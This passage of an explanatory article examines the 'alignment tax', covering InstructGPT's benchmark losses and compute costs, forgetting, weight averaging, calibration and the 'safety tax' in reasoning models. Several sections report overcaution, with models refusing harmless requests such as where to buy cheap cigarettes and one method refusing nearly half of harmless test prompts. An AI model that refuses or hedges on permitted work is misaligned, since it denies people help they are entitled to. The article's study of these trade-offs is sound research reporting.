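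The abstract of the paper, which Ouyang and colleagues also published at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, mentions "minimal performance regressions". That is fair for most of the few-shot results. The largest PPO-ptx model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, matched it on SQuAD and trailed it by about 2 points on DROP and 3 on translation. (In the main text, the team lists SQuAD among the tests on which the model still lagged. That holds for the zero-shot scores but not for these.)

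The losses were larger in the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contained no solved examples. The model was still more than 4 points behind GPT-3 on both SQuAD and translation. On DROP it lost 12.3 of GPT-3's 27.5 points, or about 45 percent, and PPO-ptx recovered very little of that. This setting is arguably closer to how people use an assistant, since few write out solved examples before they ask a question.

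The remedy's effect also depended on when training stopped. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long as usual, it began with better scores than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuAD but finished slightly below GPT-3 on both.

PPO-ptx could also undo some of the alignment. The team warned that it might bring back undesirable behaviour present in the pretraining text it reused. When people judged answers to TruthfulQA, the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the other InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size. Protecting the smallest model's benchmark scores may therefore have reduced its truthfulness somewhat.

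### What the training cost in computing

Ouyang and colleagues also reported how much computing the alignment work required. Their unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs a quadrillion calculations per second for a whole day. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 of these and PPO-ptx took 60, while the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. The extra computing therefore came to:

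$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3640} \approx 1.8\%$$

This is only part of the competitive cost. The two figures cover one run of each kind, without failed and exploratory runs, contractors' pay or researchers' salaries. The team wrote that collecting the data and running the experiments also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but gave no amounts.

Adding the old text at the rate the team chose doubled the training time. If it also doubled the computing, about 30 of the 60 petaflop/s-days went into reducing the regressions, which is 0.8 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. In Leike's later terms, OpenAI had turned some of its performance tax into a development tax. The benchmark regression shrank because the company used more computing, which test scores don't measure. The extra computing was clearly worthwhile in this case, but a comparison of test scores would look just as favourable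 if the remedy had needed fifty times as much.

Delay probably did OpenAI little harm in this case. It was already selling access to GPT-3 through its API, a service that lets other companies' software use its models, and customers could keep using GPT-3 while the team worked.

### Both meanings in one paper

The OpenAI paper uses the term in both senses. In the introduction, Ouyang and colleagues call the lower scores on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and translation "an example of an 'alignment tax'", wording that allows for other examples. In the results, the term means the benchmark regression itself. Plain PPO "suffers from" an alignment tax because its scores on several public datasets fall.

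The discussion section defines the term more broadly, as "an additional cost for aligning the model". This is close to Christiano's description of a cost he incurs by insisting on alignment, and it could include money and time. But the team applies the term only to performance. Two points earlier in the same list, the team gives computing figures as evidence that the cost of alignment is modest, but doesn't call that cost a "tax". It then calls RLHF a "low-tax" technique because it had mitigated most of the performance losses. Under the older meaning, that judgment would have to account for computing, contractors, salaries and any delay as well as performance.

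The paper is also inconsistent about whether InstructGPT has an alignment tax. In the introduction, the losses under plain PPO are an example of one, but in the discussion, they would have been a tax if the team had not found a way to reduce them. Any quoted figure therefore depends on which account one uses. On SQuAD with solved examples, the tax is almost 18 points under plain PPO and slightly less than zero after the fix.

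Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it would encourage people to use models that are unaligned but more capable. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote, and they worried about incentives to leave highly capable future systems unaligned. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kokotajlo had been making the same argument about competition between careful and careless developers. But the OpenAI team measured only lost benchmark scores, a much smaller quantity than the cost of building safe AI.

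### Whether customers would notice

The argument about adoption works only if lower test scores make a model less attractive to the people who choose it. The OpenAI paper contains evidence that these tests are a poor guide to a model's appeal. Ouyang and colleagues sorted customers' requests by type and found that about 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18 percent asked for classification or question answering, which public datasets tend to test because a computer can mark the answers. Questions about a supplied text, the kind in SQuAD and DROP, made up 2.6 percent.

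The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark datasets, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model's 79 percent of the time.

This evidence has weaknesses too. The requests came from the Playground, a web page where people try out OpenAI's models, not from companies that had built products on them. Contractors, not customers, judged the answers. A rare type of request can also be very important to whoever makes it. A company that translates French contracts might well stay with GPT-3 to avoid losing 3 points, however well InstructGPT writes stories.

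OpenAI had already made InstructGPT models the default on its API by late January 2022, despite the remaining regressions. It announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), more than a month before the InstructGPT paper came out. The company evidently thought that better answers to ordinary requests were worth more than a few points on DROP. A developer weighing the competitive cost would make the same kind of judgement, but would need information that isn't in a table of benchmark regressions.

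## Why can fine-tuning lower test scores, and can the loss be avoided?

Since InstructGPT, researchers who fine-tune language models have used "alignment tax" for almost any skill that a model loses along the way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general set of tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, which is simply the benchmark regression. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) includes a cause in its definition, "the phenomenon of RLHF training leading to the forgetting of pre-trained abilities". Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, prefer a wider meaning, "a broader degradation of model quality that encompasses both performance and calibration". (Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

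Some uses of the term "alignment tax" have little to do with making AI safe. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, fine-tuned a small model to write detailed answers about companies' financial filings, and called its loss of other skills an alignment tax. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for trade-offs between a model's values when training suppresses one value, such as power.

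Later work often drops OpenAI's original worry that a high tax would tempt developers to leave models unaligned. Hu and colleagues, for example, care about calibration because users need to know when to trust a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to stop training when the tax exceeds an acceptable level, typically a 2 to 5 percent drop in MMLU score. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique with a low "safety tax", in which it includes the difficulty of implementing the technique as well as lost capability.

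### Forgetting

A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights to improve the model's answers on new data, without checking whether the changes weaken skills that the new data never uses. Researchers call the resulting loss of skills catastrophic forgetting.

The loss seems to depend partly on how much training changes the model's outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the new task, and found that it predicted how much the model forgot of its old tasks, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at similar performance on the new task, apparently because a model that learns from its own answers tends to find a solution close to the base model.

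It is unclear how strong the relationship is. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96 for those experiments, meaning that divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its own models, methods and datasets, which means divergence accounted for about 27 percent of the variation.

Reinforcement learning can still lower test scores a lot. In OpenAI's experiments, the model trained with plain PPO scored far lower on SQuAD than the model with supervised fine-tuning alone. But the two models had not learned the new task equally well, so the result doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*.

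### Habits that the reward encourages

A model can also lose points because it has learned to give the answers its reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer cautious answers, the reward model may give cautious answers a high score even where caution is useless. The fine-tuned model then does worse on some requests without having lost the ability to answer them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that after RLHF, the model sometimes refused innocent requests or hedged too much. OpenAI said this could happen when its instructions to the people rating answers were not specific enough. An early version wouldn't say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI's remedy was to add a reward for answering requests that it knew to be safe, and a later version suggested shops with discounts. It isn't obvious that any amount of old training text would have worked instead.

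### Answers in the wrong format

Sometimes the model still gives the right answer but the scoring program doesn't recognise it. Yuan tested whether a model could extract details from a filing, including the section number. Partway through training, the model's performance appeared to collapse when scored by a program that required an exact match, which accepted only 62 percent of the answers, averaged over eight training runs. A program that also accepted "1" for "Item 1" marked 99 percent of the same answers correct.

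Even with the more tolerant scoring, accuracy had fallen by the end of training by 0.55 points on extraction, 3.52 points on writing structured commands, and 30 points on a task in which the model had to sort requests by replying with one of five labels. The fine-tuning data had favoured analytical answers of about 200 words, so a habit of writing at length may have interfered with one-label replies. Yuan doesn't settle on a cause, since three tasks are too few to establish one.

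A wrong format can also cause problems in practice. Software built to read a label will fail if it gets a paragraph, even one that contains the right label. The model still has the skill, but the customer can't use it until someone changes the prompt, the software or the model.

### Hidden skills and lost ones

A model can retain knowledge even when it answers questions about it incorrectly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

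The team then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The model scored nearly 100 percent when retrained after those 150 steps, and 96 percent when retrained at the end of training on the new people. The retraining didn't include the answers to the test, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to use knowledge that the model still had.

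Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that such a loss can partly reverse without retraining on old material. When they fine-tuned a model only on new facts, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then declined slowly.

They argue that fine-tuning first shifts the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, toward the answers that are common in the new data. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the information is still there, but the model no longer selects the right answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift starts to interfere with those too, and further training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting loss. A single test score can't show how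 much of a drop comes from the temporary shift.

These experiments tested factual recall, which is simpler to study than translation or reading comprehension, and neither used RLHF. But OpenAI's results on DROP suggest something similar. The largest PPO-ptx model scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 without solved examples in the prompt and 2 points below with them. Examples can't restore a lost skill, so much of the larger gap probably came from how the model answered. Examples didn't narrow the gap in this way for plain PPO on SQuAD.

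Different remedies should therefore work for different causes:

| Main cause | What should restore the score | What should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge or skill | Training on the lost material again | Better prompts, tolerant scoring, or brief practice on other questions of the same type |
| A habit the reward encourages | A reward that stops favouring the habit, or less training on the old reward | Tolerant scoring, if the answers themselves are worse |
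| A changed answer format | Tolerant scoring, clearer instructions or solved examples | Teaching the underlying subject again |

The causes can occur together. If a better prompt restores a skill, the skill was still there, but it may also be there when prompting fails. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, recovering it took some retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends diagnosing catastrophic forgetting when the base model succeeds at a task and the fine-tuned model completely fails, but that test would probably have led Zheng and colleagues to the wrong diagnosis.

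The same guide uses "alignment tax" only for lost skills that a prompt can recover, and distinguishes it from catastrophic forgetting. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Yong Lin and colleagues, instead calls the tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue".

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues began this work in 2023 with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning on conversations, then trained the model mainly with a best-of-n method. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the top-scoring answer to each prompt.

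"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" tested reading comprehension with SQuAD and DROP, translation from French to English, and common sense with four sets of multiple-choice questions. As training went on, the reward rose while reading and translation got steadily worse. Common sense improved at first and then declined. This pattern is consistent with either forgetting or a reward that encourages unhelpful habits, because more training increases both forgetting and those habits.

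The team tried several ways to protect the old skills, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and training only a small number of added parameters. Each reduced the benchmark regression, but each also reduced the reward. The best trade-off in nearly every comparison came from averaging the model's weights before and after RLHF:

$$\theta = a\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

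Here θ stands for all the weights, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.70 after it, then a = 0.2 gives an averaged weight of 0.54. The averaged network is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

Lin and colleagues recommend a = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. This is surprising because, by the formula, the result is four-fifths the old model. They also developed a version that uses a different value of a for each third of the network, and applied it, with an average a of 0.2, to two openly available models. The models' makers had aligned both with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

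| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4's answers, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| French to English | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every number rose, some only slightly. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the original loss the averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tax remains.

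### Why averaging can beat a stronger penalty

In a separate experiment with PPO, Lin and colleagues compared averaging against KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties preserved more of the old skills, but averaging preserved more than the penalties did at the same reward.

One likely reason, as with InstructGPT, is that the penalty covers only the prompts used in RLHF. The penalty also works against the reward throughout training. With averaging, the model can learn from the reward first, and the developer can then try several values of a without retraining.

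The team also offers a theoretical reason. Suppose each model relies on n weak clues, each of which fails with probability p, and the two models have m clues in common. In a simplified classifier, accuracy rises with these quantities:

$$\text{one model: } (1-p)\sqrt{n} \qquad\qquad \text{averaged model: } (1-p)\frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+m}}$$

If the models use all the same clues, then m equals n, the two quantities are equal, and averaging gains nothing. If they share none, the second quantity becomes $(1-p)\sqrt{2n}$, the same as for a single model with twice as many clues. A penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one might prevent it from learning different clues.

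The gain disappears if the two tasks are unrelated, because clues for one are useless for the other. Lin and colleagues expected different language tasks to have the most in common in the layers nearest the input, where a network handles basic features such as word representations. When they averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved. This result supports the theory, although a real language model is far more complicated than the classifier.

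PPO was unstable in these experiments, and training collapsed when the penalty was below 0.05. This weakens the comparison with penalties, because a penalty might work better with a more stable version of PPO.

Averaging also did better than replaying old training text, the idea behind PPO-ptx, on common sense and translation, but not on reading. Even the largest replay sample was only 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in OpenLLaMA's training data, or about 0.13 percent, so it may have missed much of what the model needed to retain. (The paper gives 0.03 percent, which matches 400 million tokens.)

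Averaging may be less useful in other settings. Zheng and colleagues tried several existing remedies on their biography data, including model merging, and none raised accuracy on the old task above 22 percent. Keeping the layers nearest the input fixed during training raised that accuracy from 11 to 44 percent.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model can keep its test score and still become less useful. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after, so the alignment tax by this measure was −0.3 points. But on a subset of MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse.

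Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence and compute:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model is 90 percent confident in every answer but only 60 percent are right, the error is 0.30. A company that wants to send uncertain cases to a person would have trouble using such a model, because it rarely seems uncertain.

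Hu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of seven models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy rose for three models and fell for four, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 3 points. Calibration error rose for all seven, from 0.02–0.07 in the base versions to 0.33–0.66 in the post-trained versions.

Earlier studies disagree about which stage of training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions harmed it and that RLHF added little further harm. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF slightly improved calibration when it started from a base model and worsened it when it started from an instruction-tuned one. Some of the information lost from a model's probabilities may survive in the confidence it states. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence figures GPT-4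 wrote out were better calibrated than the probabilities the network assigned to its answers.

Hu and colleagues used a form of weight averaging to recover calibration. They merged a base model with its post-trained version, and got these results for Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google:

| Measure | Base | Half of each | 10% base, 90% post-trained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | 42.4 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
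| MMLU-Pro calibration error | 0.024 | 0.265 | 0.430 | 0.533 |
| Following instructions (IFEval, %) | 19.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Avoiding toxic text (ToxiGen) | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |

The half-and-half model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the base model or the post-trained model, and it has half the calibration error of the post-trained model. But it is much worse at following instructions, and its safety score is about the same as the base model's. Even the 10 percent merge loses 28 points on ToxiGen. Merging removed much of the alignment, so a developer who looked only at MMLU-Pro would be wrong to conclude that it had eliminated the tax.

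Lin and colleagues may have avoided the loss of instruction-following because they averaged with a model that already had supervised fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues averaged with the base model. Hu and colleagues warn developers to run thorough safety tests, but also claim that no merged model is less safe than its base model. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B slightly contradict this, since every merge scored between 1 and 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen.

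### Fewer different answers

Post-training can also make a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) calls this loss of variety the alignment tax and examines how it affects estimates of uncertainty. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, this method detects no uncertainty.

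Variety also matters when a model can make many attempts and a program can check which ones succeed. In an invented example, a base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of ten tasks on any attempt, while its post-trained version always solves five of them and never solves the others. With one attempt per task, the base model solves 10 percent of the tasks on average and the post-trained model solves 50 percent. With 50 attempts per task, the base model's average rises to 99.5 percent, while the post-trained model still solves 50 percent.

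*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in real models. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three tests that require several steps and software tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, each task was attempted 128 times. Post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma-4-31B always solved from 0 to 26 percent, but it also raised the share the model never solved from 12.4 to 44 percent.

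The setup may favour the base models somewhat. The team gave them extra help with formatting their actions, but withheld it from the post-trained models because they performed worse with it. The team also turned off the post-trained models' extended reasoning in the main comparison.

Their "sharpening tax" measures how much more the base model gains from repeated attempts. If $p_k$ is the share of tasks that a model can expect to solve at least once in k attempts, its gain from up to K attempts is:

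$$S(K) = \frac{p_K - \bar{p}}{1 - p_1}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_1$ to $p_{K-1}$, and the tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's. The tax was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons at 128 attempts. But a positive tax doesn't always mean that the base model solves more tasks. Suppose the base model solves 50 percent of tasks in one attempt and 75 percent in two, while the post-trained model solves 80 and 84 percent. Then S(2) is 0.5 for the base model and 0.2 for the post-trained model, so the tax is 0.3, even though the post-trained model solves more tasks with either one or two attempts.

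Oh and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the loss during reinforcement learning. Their method estimates how hard each task is for the model, then samples more varied answers to hard tasks and less varied answers to easy ones. In two simulated environments, models trained this way had a smaller sharpening tax than models trained with a fixed amount of randomness. They also solved more tasks, on the first attempt and over many attempts.

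## Does training a model to be safe make it reason worse?

Post-training usually teaches a model to be useful, by following instructions and giving the kind of answers people like, and at the same time to avoid harm, mostly by refusing dangerous requests. If test scores fall afterwards, that alone doesn't show which of the two caused it. The InstructGPT results have this ambiguity because a single reward model scored each answer as a whole.

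An experimenter can separate the two by taking a model that is already useful and adding only safety training. Since 2025, researchers have often done this with reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, and many of them call the loss a "safety tax". Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as:

$$T = \max\big(0,\ J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

Here J is the average score on harmless reasoning problems, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ is the model after it. By this definition, the tax is zero rather than negative if the model's score rises.

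*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase more loosely, treating "safety tax" and "alignment tax" as the same thing. It defines them as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning inevitably causes, but the experiments don't show that the loss is inevitable.

### A reasoning model learns to refuse

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Other researchers had made it by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary assistant, on problems with written-out reasoning. Huang's team then fine-tuned all of the model's weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, making five passes through the set.

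The researchers compared two safety datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the reasoning is long and varies with the question.

They measured reasoning with 30 competition problems (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 other mathematics problems (MATH500). For safety, they gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and had another model count the harmful answers. All figures are percentages:

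| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the model's share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. Safety training with DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as it had before reasoning training.

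The team repeated the comparison on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, using only GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by 1 point and LIMO's by 8, while LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Huang and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but SafeChain made LIMO worse at reasoning without making it safer.

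### What might have caused the loss

Their experiment shows that two datasets, used in one way, made three models reason worse. That isn't enough to support their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, or to establish that learning to refuse did the damage. DirectRefusal makes the model practise the same five-second thought 5,000 times, so it may also teach the model to stop thinking early. A third dataset, with harmless questions and equally short reasoning, would have helped separate these explanations.

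The team also used only supervised fine-tuning, and they warn that reinforcement learning might give different results. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, used reinforcement learning in R1's final training stage to make the model helpful and harmless while continuing to improve its reasoning. The two-stage experiment therefore simplifies what at least one developer did.

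### One dataset and very different losses

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller loss. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a written safety policy, had it reason about harmful requests, and kept 1,000 examples that another model had given top scores. They used these examples to fine-tune five models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. Average safety rose by 40 points and average reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gained 1.3 points in overall reasoning accuracy, although it solved two fewer of the 30 AIME problems.

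Other researchers have since tried the STAR-1 data. Sun and colleagues used it as a comparison for their own method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tried it on a smaller version of s1.1. These are the average reasoning scores for models with about 7 billion parameters:

| Experiment | Model | Before STAR-1 | After STAR-1 | Change |
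|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 57.4 | −3.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | −4.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 40.7 | −17.1 |

The tests differ somewhat from row to row, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 13 points or more. Model size can't explain it either. One possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Xie's team set it five times as high as Wang's team did. Another is how well the data matched the model, since R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1 and Wang's models had already learned from R1. Huang's team suspected something similar when SafeChain, which also came from a DeepSeek model, did so little damage to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

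Some of the 17 points may also come from how Xie's team scored answers. They cut off each response after 5,000 tokens, which could lower the score of a model that reasons at length. They also report 19.2 percent on MATH500 for the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Wang's team reports 65.2 percent for what appears to be the same model. A scoring program that misses so many correct answers could exaggerate a loss or hide one. Nobody has varied the learning rate, the model and the scoring one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the difference.

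### Changing less of the network

The most direct reply to Huang's team keeps their DirectRefusal data and changes the training method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original table of weights W alone and adds a restricted correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers independently, while a correction with r = 1 depends on 8,000.

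On models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, full fine-tuning made reasoning worse, as Huang's team had found. LoRA with r = 1 made the models about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. It caused small losses in some areas, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's coding, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. This is strong evidence against an unavoidable trade-off, because both methods used the same order of training and the same refusals.

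Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusal depends on only a few directions in a network's weights, and that full fine-tuning needlessly changes many others. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that unnecessary changes do less harm to a skill spread over many directions, as they believe reasoning is. Their method didn't give a good balance on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and they attribute this to instruction-following being a simpler skill. But that model is also much smaller than the others, and they didn't test a reasoning model of the same size.

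A restricted correction can also be too weak. When Xie's team trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with a variant of LoRA, its scores on the three main safety tests didn't change. The team also had s1.1-7B rewrite the examples in its own words before training. With the same variant of LoRA, the rewritten data raised its average safety score from 38.3 to 98.7 percent and its reasoning score slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2.

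Rewriting helped with full fine-tuning too. The original DirectRefusal data reduced the model's reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5, but the rewritten data reduced it only to 48.7. On s1.1-32B, the score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original data and to 60.1 with the rewritten data. Xie's team argues that unfamiliar text pulls a model away from its usual way of reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that models forget more when their outputs change more. But *ThinkSafe* (2026), which also has models generate their own safety data, cautions that closeness to the original model doesn't by itself determine how well the trained model performs.

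Under full fine-tuning, the rewritten data led to slightly lower safety than the original data. On a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, s1.1-7B's safety score was 91.2 percent with the rewritten data and 98.8 percent with the original.

### Rewarding safe answers

Sun's team tested reinforcement learning, which Huang's team had left out. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using a single reward for safe answers. Two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, also lowered average reasoning scores, but by 0.9 to 3.8 points rather than 31.

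Their own method, SAVeR², mixes safety training with ordinary reasoning problems and corrects for conflicts between them. At each step, the training program calculates one adjustment that would improve safety ($g_s$) and one that would improve reasoning ($g_r$). If the two pull against each other, it removes the conflicting part of the safety adjustment:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

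For example, if $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−3, 4), their dot product is −3 and the corrected safety adjustment is (0, 4). This adjustment no longer makes the model worse at reasoning, at least for very small steps.

With this method, average reasoning scores changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points for the smallest, middle and largest models. The team says the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but they compared models that had practised mathematics and coding during safety training with models that hadn't. A better baseline would be the same model given the same practice but no safety training. The averages also hide a drop on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, where the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent.

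### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines legitimate requests, as an early version of GPT-4 did when asked about cheap cigarettes. Mathematics tests can't detect it, since nothing in an algebra problem sounds dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench can, because they contain harmless prompts with risky-sounding words, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains. (An invented example is "How do I kill a process on my computer?")

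*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to the training data. Harmful questions contain plenty of ordinary wording, and a model trained to refuse them may learn to associate that wording with refusal too.

Sun's team measured over-refusal on three sets of harmless requests, using versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average safety score (%) |
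|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests added | 22.3 | 96.1 |

The safety scores in the fourth row match those of the model in the team's main results, so the model that lost only 0.7 points of reasoning also refused almost half of these harmless requests. Adding harmless requests to the training cut that share by more than half and reduced safety by about 3 points, but the model still refused far more often than it did before safety training. These requests are chosen to be confusing, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

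SafeChain avoids the problem mainly because it changes the model very little. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found the same pattern, with few refusals of harmless requests but limited protection against harmful ones.

Over-refusal also seems to appear after much less training than the loss of reasoning. In one experiment by Xie's team, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent as the number of safety examples rose from 100 to 600. But ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to make the model refuse about half of XSTest's harmless prompts, roughly the same share as with 1,000.

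Deciding which requests are harmless also takes judgement. Huang's team uses a model's refusal to name a Spanish swear word as an example of successful safety training, but a translator could reasonably consider that refusal a fault.

### Is this closer to the first meaning?

Unlike a raw base model, a reasoning model without safety training is something a careless company could sell. In that respect, the score it loses through safety training is a better estimate of how much performance a company gives up by being cautious.

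The safety tax is still only a difference in test scores. Huang's team also measured the computing time for safety training, about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight high-end chips, but didn't include it in the tax. The broader definition in *Alignment Pretraining* is closer to the competitive cost.

Some researchers now also use the term "monitorability tax" for the capability a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable to people who check it. It is unclear how often developers would have to make this trade-off, because *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's capability and how well its reasoning can be monitored. This tax is closer in purpose to what Yudkowsky described in 2017, when he listed inspecting an AI's internal reasoning among the precautions that would slow a careful project.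 Refusal training mostly makes a system harder for people to misuse, while Yudkowsky and Christiano were mainly worried about systems that pursue the wrong goals themselves.

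## Can an alignment tax be negative?

If the alignment tax is a drop in benchmark scores, it can be negative, as the gains on TruthfulQA showed. But people who speak of a negative alignment tax usually mean a method that makes a system both safer and more capable, which developers would want even if they didn't care about safety. An experiment can support this stronger claim only if it measures both safety and capability, and compares the system with one a developer might realistically have built instead.

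### Large models that gained from RLHF

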